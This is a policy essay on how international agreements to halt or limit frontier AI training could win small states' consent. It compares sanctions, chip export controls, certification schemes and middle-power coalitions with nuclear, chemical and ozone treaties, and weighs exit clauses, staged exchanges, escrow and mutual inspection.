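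Force has a mixed record against nuclear programs. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In Petrovics's adjusted results, states that had been targeted in military disputes had 2.8 times the odds of cutting back their nuclear programs, but also 1.9 times the odds of expanding them.

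### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade restrictions as a penalty. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards for civilian AI and certify each country whose regulators enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries.

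The United States similarly bars a foreign airline from starting new US services if its country's aviation authority falls below international safety standards, even if the airline itself is safe.

Members of a sanctions coalition usually have a reason to keep trading with the target and let others bear the cost. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should eventually have to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A country that kept buying from outsiders would then risk losing its own access to certified markets.

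The plan depends most on the cooperation of large importers, such as the United States, the European Union and China. A country that exported manufactured goods and developed its own AI for its factories would lose the most by staying out, while one that exported coffee and used American chatbots would lose little, provided the United States was certified. Joining could require little work from governments that lacked staff, since the organization could monitor companies for them. States without frontier developers would also sit on its board.

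Enforcement would be difficult because a customs officer cannot see whether a banned model helped design a shipment of car parts. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may find AI products almost impossible to check unless they can rely on each other's standards. The plan assumes that governments can first agree on those standards. If the standards allowed national models such as Apertus, far fewer states would need to be threatened into joining.

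### A coalition led by middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a coalition that could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. The coalition would also claim a right to use force in extreme cases.

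The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India would just meet both thresholds, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of the population. Without India or China, the population threshold is hard to reach. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh together have about 1.5 billion people, which is too few. Populous countries with small AI sectors could therefore demand a lot in return for joining.

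As more countries joined, outsiders would lose more trade, and each superpower could gain an advantage over the other by joining first. According to the proposal, these incentives might fail if the superpowers thought superintelligence was close, because they might then endure almost any economic loss to get it.

Members would also have to withstand American pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that even a much milder middle-power effort could lead the United States to threaten tighter chip licensing or use its security ties to discourage participation. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory and materials that American companies need, but Brookings advises against using these as leverage because that would invite a confrontation.

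Small states that trade heavily with both sides would be especially exposed. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperates on AI supply chains. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. If a middle-power coalition punished outsiders while the United States punished the coalition's members, a country like Kazakhstan could face a penalty whether or not it joined the coalition.

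### How long control over chips could last

The threat to withhold chips is strong today because so few companies can make them, but the Cold War gives some reason to doubt that it would stay strong. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that such controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and the article describes today's controls on China as similarly porous.

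A holdout would need very few smuggled chips to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. About 660 H100s, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled to China through 2025, could reach it in about 18 days.

Whether China joins the coalition matters even more. If it stayed out, it could sell its own chips to other outsiders once it made enough for export, and each sale would weaken the penalty. Chinese companies have also published open-weight models close to the frontier, and the coalition could not take those models back.

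Better training methods could weaken the ban even if no chips leaked. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Belfield's proposal, would take about 3,200 H100s a year. The table shows how the number of H100s would fall if the compute needed for a given capability dropped threefold each year.

| Years from now | H100s needed for a year-long run |
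|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,060 |
| 2 | 350 |
| 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 40 |

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect them to struggle below 100. At the historical pace, a run of this kind would shrink in a little over three years from a size inspectors might find to one they would probably miss. A halt on research in the leading countries should slow this, though nobody knows by how much.

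Threats to cut off access to AI can speed up states' search for alternatives. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings treats this as a warning to countries that depend on foreign AI. It recommends that middle powers stockpile advanced chips, support regional chipmakers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Those precautions make sense for each country, but they would make a later chip ban less effective.

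### Whether forced consent is fair or durable

Many small states did nothing to create the danger from advanced AI. A coalition that cut off their chip supply would be punishing them for rejecting rules they had little part in writing, which is close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan fears. A government that signed under threat might also hide an AI project or leave when the coalition weakened. North Korea left the NPT and kept its weapons despite severe sanctions.

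Using export controls as penalties can damage the export control system more generally. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that the multilateral export control groups base their rules on shared security concerns and do not single out countries. It warns that widespread use of controls against particular states, or for purely strategic ends, could undermine the groups' legitimacy. An AI chip ban that applied equally to every non-party would avoid part of this problem, but not if the leading powers exempted friendly states.

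Supporters of penalties can reply that the major nonproliferation regimes have all combined penalties with rewards. States that join the NPT can receive civilian technology, and suppliers restrict sales to those that refuse full inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention offer each other assistance and limit their chemical trade with non-members. The Montreal Protocol had both a fund and a ban on trade with non-members. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable trade ban, but the Australia Group's export controls partly fill the gap. MIRI likewise wants to combine penalties with access to the coalition's computing power.

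This history supports some penalties better than others. The chemical convention's ban on trading a second class of listed chemicals with non-members began three years after the treaty took effect, so governments had time to join. The ban covers only chemicals the convention controls, and a state can escape it by joining. A ban on selling AI chips to outsiders could follow the same pattern. The power to withhold ordinary chips or bomb a data center goes much further.

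Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They include it in the draft because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written conditions may help prevent misuse. A small state might prefer those conditions to an unwritten threat if it believed the two powers would keep to them.

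## Equal terms, a say in the rules, and promises that can be believed

States may also doubt that the two powers would keep their word about rewards. A government may find an offer large enough and still refuse it because the rules favor the countries that wrote them, or because it expects a later government in the paying country to end the payments. Older treaties differ widely on both points.

### One unequal treaty and one equal one

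The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by then, so no other country can qualify. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such category of members.

| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention |
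|---|---|---|
| Who may keep the weapons | Five states | Nobody |
| What possessors promise | To negotiate disarmament "in good faith" | To destroy their stocks by a deadline |
| Who must accept inspections | States without nuclear weapons | Every member |
| Who can block an amendment | The five, and members of the IAEA's board | Any member |

The promise to negotiate in Article VI of the NPT has no deadline. The chemical convention set a deadline of 2007, with extensions to 2012 at the latest. The United States missed both dates but continued destroying its declared stock and finished in July 2023. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons that members had declared (OPCW, 2023).

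Equal terms brought the Chemical Weapons Convention only slightly more members than the NPT, 193 compared with 191. But India and Pakistan, which have always refused to join the NPT, both joined the convention, and India destroyed the stock it declared. India's main complaint about the NPT has been that it discriminates. This suggests that equality matters, though both countries also needed chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones.

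The great powers could accept equal rules for chemical weapons partly because they no longer valued the weapons highly. They do value AI highly, so a small state that asks them to give up as much as it does is asking for far more than the Chemical Weapons Convention required.

### What the unmet promise has cost

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

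NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that at the four-week 2026 conference the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

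The five nuclear powers disagreed about much at the conference, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure mainly on the Iran conflict and predicts that many other members will conclude that the five no longer care about the rest of the bargain.

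Experts disagree about how much the inequality itself is to blame. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each deadlock came from a single regional issue: a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) argues that the problem is deeper, because governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate instead of as parts of one exchange.

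Goodman's account fits the three conferences better, since none of them broke down over Article VI. The unmet promise to disarm has done harm in other ways. Brazil declared in 2008 that it would accept no further nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it still has not signed the Additional Protocol. More than 90 countries have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But only North Korea has left the NPT. States that resent unequal terms seem to stay in the treaty but refuse to accept further restrictions.

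That would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. As training methods improve, its members would repeatedly have to accept lower ceilings and inspections of smaller groups of chips.

### What equal terms would mean for AI

A uniform ceiling would still leave the leaders with their existing models. Suppose a leading state has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a latecomer could match that model under the ceiling in a little over four years. But the draft restricts the research that produces these gains, which makes the halt safer and would also preserve the leaders' advantage.

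The United States met a similar objection in 1946 when it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would run all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz also notes a warning that clubs of technologically advanced states could deepen the division between countries.

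The strictest way to make the terms more equal would be to require the leading states to retire every model trained above the ceiling, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed their stockpiles. American and Chinese AI companies would lose most of their business, and nobody could recall open-weight models already released. Small states would also lose services they already use, so few would be likely to ask for this.

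Equal access would suit them better. The leaders could keep their models, and poor countries would still be customers, but the leaders would have to offer every member the same terms as their own citizens, including the price and the rules for suspending access.

Latecomers could also have a higher ceiling for a limited time, just as developing countries had extra years to comply with the ozone treaty. A ceiling of 5×10^24 FLOP, for example, would roughly match the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download, so a national model at that scale would add little danger at first. Better methods would later produce a stronger model with the same compute, so the exception would have to shrink or expire. It would also have to be limited to a few jointly run and inspected projects, since a hundred separate ones would be very hard to monitor.

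### Seats and votes

Many small states want a say in decisions as well as equal limits. The MIRI draft would give them little say, because its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, which would help the Netherlands or South Korea more than Barbados.

The chemical convention shows how a larger body could still act fast. Its Executive Council has 41 members, chosen from every region, and takes major decisions by a two-thirds majority without vetoes. If one member state demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. This avoids the delay of winning a vote first, but the procedure is untested because no member state has ever demanded such an inspection.

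The ozone treaty's voting rule protects both rich and poor countries. When members cannot reach consensus on changing the reduction schedule, a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Suppose an AI agreement had a similar rule and 150 members, ten of them with large AI sectors. If everyone voted, a change would need 100 votes, including at least six of the ten and 71 of the other 140, so neither group could impose a rule on the other.

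The United States and China would probably refuse this arrangement, because six of the ten could outvote them. They might accept a weaker version in which each could veto raising the ceilings and the smaller members could collectively veto the rules that affect them most, such as those on when a supplier may cut off access. Emergency restrictions could take effect at once and lapse after six months unless the wider membership confirmed them. That would keep much of the speed Scher and colleagues want.

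The United Nations currently lets states discuss AI but does not give them this kind of vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a dialogue on AI governance open to all governments. The panel summarizes evidence but does not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They could help small states form common positions before negotiations begin, but neither can set a limit on training.

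### How long the limits last

A state that starts behind has good reason to ask when it will be allowed to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose lifting their restrictions once that is safe. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. None of these conditions comes with a date, and the leading states would have most of the experts needed to judge whether they had been met.

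Lennart Finke surveyed the exit terms of older agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026. He found no treaty that sets a test for when its purpose has been achieved and the whole agreement should end. Most instead say how a single country can leave. The table compares some of these treaties with the two AI proposals.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has given notice |
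|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Indefinite | 6 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Indefinite | 1 year | United States, twice |
| MIRI draft | Until the dangers are under control | 12 months | |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 | 4 months | |

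Finke rated seven kinds of condition for relaxing limits by how well each would track the danger, how easily members could verify it, how much freedom it would leave them and how well it had worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the limits would end whether or not AI had become safe. Progress in safety research would track the danger best, though members might disagree about how much is enough. An absence of AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

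He therefore recommends five-year limits, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

The four-month notice period is based on how fast a data center can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building one. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the site was ready. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

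This calculation mainly serves the leading states. His scenario assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while most states with small AI sectors may not have. When the limits lapse four months after a state gives notice, a leading state with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, while a small state without a large data center could do little. Other members would therefore have little warning beyond the notice period itself, so small states would be safer if countries with many chips had to give longer notice.

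An easy exit still makes signing less risky for a government that is unsure about the danger or the other members' good faith. A fixed term also gives it something to bargain with later. NPT members without nuclear weapons gave up that advantage in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ran out and they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return they received promises of a nuclear test ban and of efforts toward a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has never entered into force and the zone does not exist, but the states that wanted them can no longer press for them by withholding an extension.

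Repeated renewals would give small states more influence but make the halt less secure. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might be too short. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends if members cannot agree, so a leading state that wanted to resume training would only have to block a deal. If the limits instead continued by default, a small state could not count on ever being released from them.

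### Why each side fears going first

Even fair terms are worth little if a government doubts that others will keep them. In the earlier example, access to AI was worth 10 to a small state and accepting a limit meant a loss of 4. If the state has to accept the limit first, it expects to gain only if it thinks the chance of receiving the access is above 40%. If the supplier delivers first, the state can take the access and ignore the limit.

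The Baruch Plan also ran into difficulty over the order of steps. The United States would have given up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed, and the two never agreed.

Governments considering an AI agreement would also remember two more recent cases, in addition to Russia's attack on Ukraine.

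Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. American and British experts removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment within months. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's government used force against an uprising, the UN Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft attacked his forces. Rebels killed him that October.

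During NATO's 2011 bombing of Libya, North Korea's government said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. This was overstated. Libya was probably years from having a bomb, some of its centrifuge parts were still in their crates, and it received the economic benefits it had been promised. Nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm cares about his own survival, and would notice that cooperating did not save Gaddafi.

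The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a clearer case of a broken exchange. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The main sanctions ended only in January 2016, after the IAEA had confirmed this work, so Iran largely had to act first. The deal also let the other parties restore UN sanctions without a veto if Iran cheated, while Iran's only remedy if they cheated was to resume its own program.

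In March 2015, before the nuclear deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The European parties stayed in, but American sanctions also threatened foreign companies, so most large European firms left Iran.

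Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level. That month the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and in September Britain, France and Germany had the UN sanctions restored. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

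The United States withdrew the reward while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. That gives other governments a reason to distrust American offers, even if critics of the deal are right that Iran never gave up its ambitions and that the limits were temporary. A formal treaty might have been somewhat harder to leave, but the United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, after giving the required six months' notice.

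Iran complained at the 2026 conference that its declared and inspected sites had become targets. If an AI agreement required states to declare their data centers and allowed members to bomb such centers in some circumstances, states would have to believe that declaring a site would not make an attack more likely.

### Eighteen days without two models

The June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a supplier's government can withdraw access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on June 12 and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

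The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the method was dangerous enough to justify the order. About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but foreign users had to wait longer.

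The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

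The episode makes access to American models a weaker reward for restraint. The order made no exception for allies, so good behavior would not have protected a state. Foreign governments had no part in setting the terms for restoring service, and a contract with Anthropic could not override the order. A small state that had given up its own large models in return for this access would have had no equivalent to fall back on.

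In the government's defense, the interruption was short and concerned a possible security flaw. Any serious AI agreement would need a way to suspend a dangerous model quickly. But the agreement could require that a suspension apply to domestic and foreign users alike, that the supplier explain it to an international body within days, and that the suspension end unless that body approved an extension.

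Equal treatment would matter most. The June order also cut off American customers, which probably added to the pressure to end it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If they adopt them, a future order could affect only foreigners and last much longer.

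### Staged exchange

Both sides risk less if they exchange in small steps. If the state and supplier in the example divide their bargain into ten equal stages, the state loses at most 0.4 from a broken promise instead of 4, and the supplier loses at most 1 instead of 10. Ukraine exchanged warheads for reactor fuel in this way.

The chemical convention applied the idea to countries that distrusted each other's weapons. Its rules on the *Order of destruction* are meant to ensure "undiminished security during the destruction period". Each country with chemical weapons had to destroy at least 1% of its most dangerous stock within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and the rest within ten, so that no country disarmed long before the others. Leading AI states could likewise lower their training limits in steps as smaller states registered their chips and admitted inspectors.

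Carrying out a deal in stages keeps a state from losing everything in one betrayal, but it cannot protect a promise that must last beyond the final stage, as Ukraine discovered. A halt on training has no final stage unless the state must also dismantle its chips.

### Money held by a third party

A payer can deposit money with a third party, who releases it once the other side has done what it promised. The United States and Iran used this method in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once it confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Part of it repaid bank loans, and some stayed in reserve for disputed claims.

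A deposit removes the risk that a new government or parliament will refuse to pay. Replacing the AI budgets of 100 smaller states for five years would take a deposit of $10 billion, assuming, as earlier, that they total $2 billion a year. The holder may still come under pressure to withhold the money. In 2023, $6 billion of Iranian money went to Qatar for humanitarian purchases as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar not to let Iran use it. A deposit also doesn't guarantee supplies of chips or models.

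### Computing power on the recipient's soil

A state that has chips and a copy of a model in its own territory can keep using them after a quarrel with the supplier. Even sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could produce about a billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, at the speed assumed earlier for an emergency reserve. In a country of ten million, that is about 100 tokens per person per day, enough for hospitals and emergency services if the state rationed the tokens.

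Local chips remove the risk of a sudden cutoff if they can run without the supplier's remote approval. The state still depends on the supplier for replacements and better models. The coalition takes on more risk, because a larger installation could be seized and used for forbidden training.

### Several suppliers

If each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year and their decisions are unrelated, a customer with two suppliers has a 1% chance of losing both in the same year, and a customer with three has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them. The UAE protected its reactor fuel supply by using several suppliers.

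But AI suppliers' decisions are often related. The June order would have affected any company that built its service on Fable 5, wherever that company was based. A mix of American, Chinese and open-weight models would give better protection from any one government. That mix would also make it harder for the coalition to punish a state that really had cheated, unless the suppliers had agreed in advance to act on a neutral body's findings.

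### An international operator

A body representing all members could own the chips, run the models and allocate access under published rules. Its decisions would not change with an American election, and it could refuse an order that singled out one nationality.

The machines would still have to be in some country, whose government could cut the power or send in the police. The IAEA faced a similar problem with its fuel bank, and needed an agreement with Kazakhstan on the site's legal status and transit agreements with Russia and China to move uranium in and out. An AI operator could reduce this risk by putting copies in several countries and leasing capacity on different cable routes. But it would still need new chips from the same few manufacturers, and the leading states could control it from within if they chose its director or could block its decisions.

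### Inspecting both sides

The five nuclear powers have volunteered only some civilian sites for inspection. Under an AI agreement, small states would need to know that the leading AI states had stopped training larger models, since protection from those models is much of what small states gain by joining. They could pool their money and specialists to send joint inspectors to American and Chinese data centers. The inspectors could also check that promised chips and computing time had arrived.

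The leading states would worry about losing commercial and military secrets to inspectors from dozens of countries. Instruments that report only the size and type of a computation would reveal less than a visit, but small states would need to help design and test the instruments before trusting the results.

Mutual inspection removes much of the fear of secret cheating, but it does not protect against a country leaving openly, as the United States left the Iran deal. Small states could prepare for that by adding a clause that ends their own obligations if a leading state withdraws or resumes large training runs. Few of them could then train a competing model, but the leader would risk losing their inspections, their export controls and their refusal to shelter its rivals' developers.
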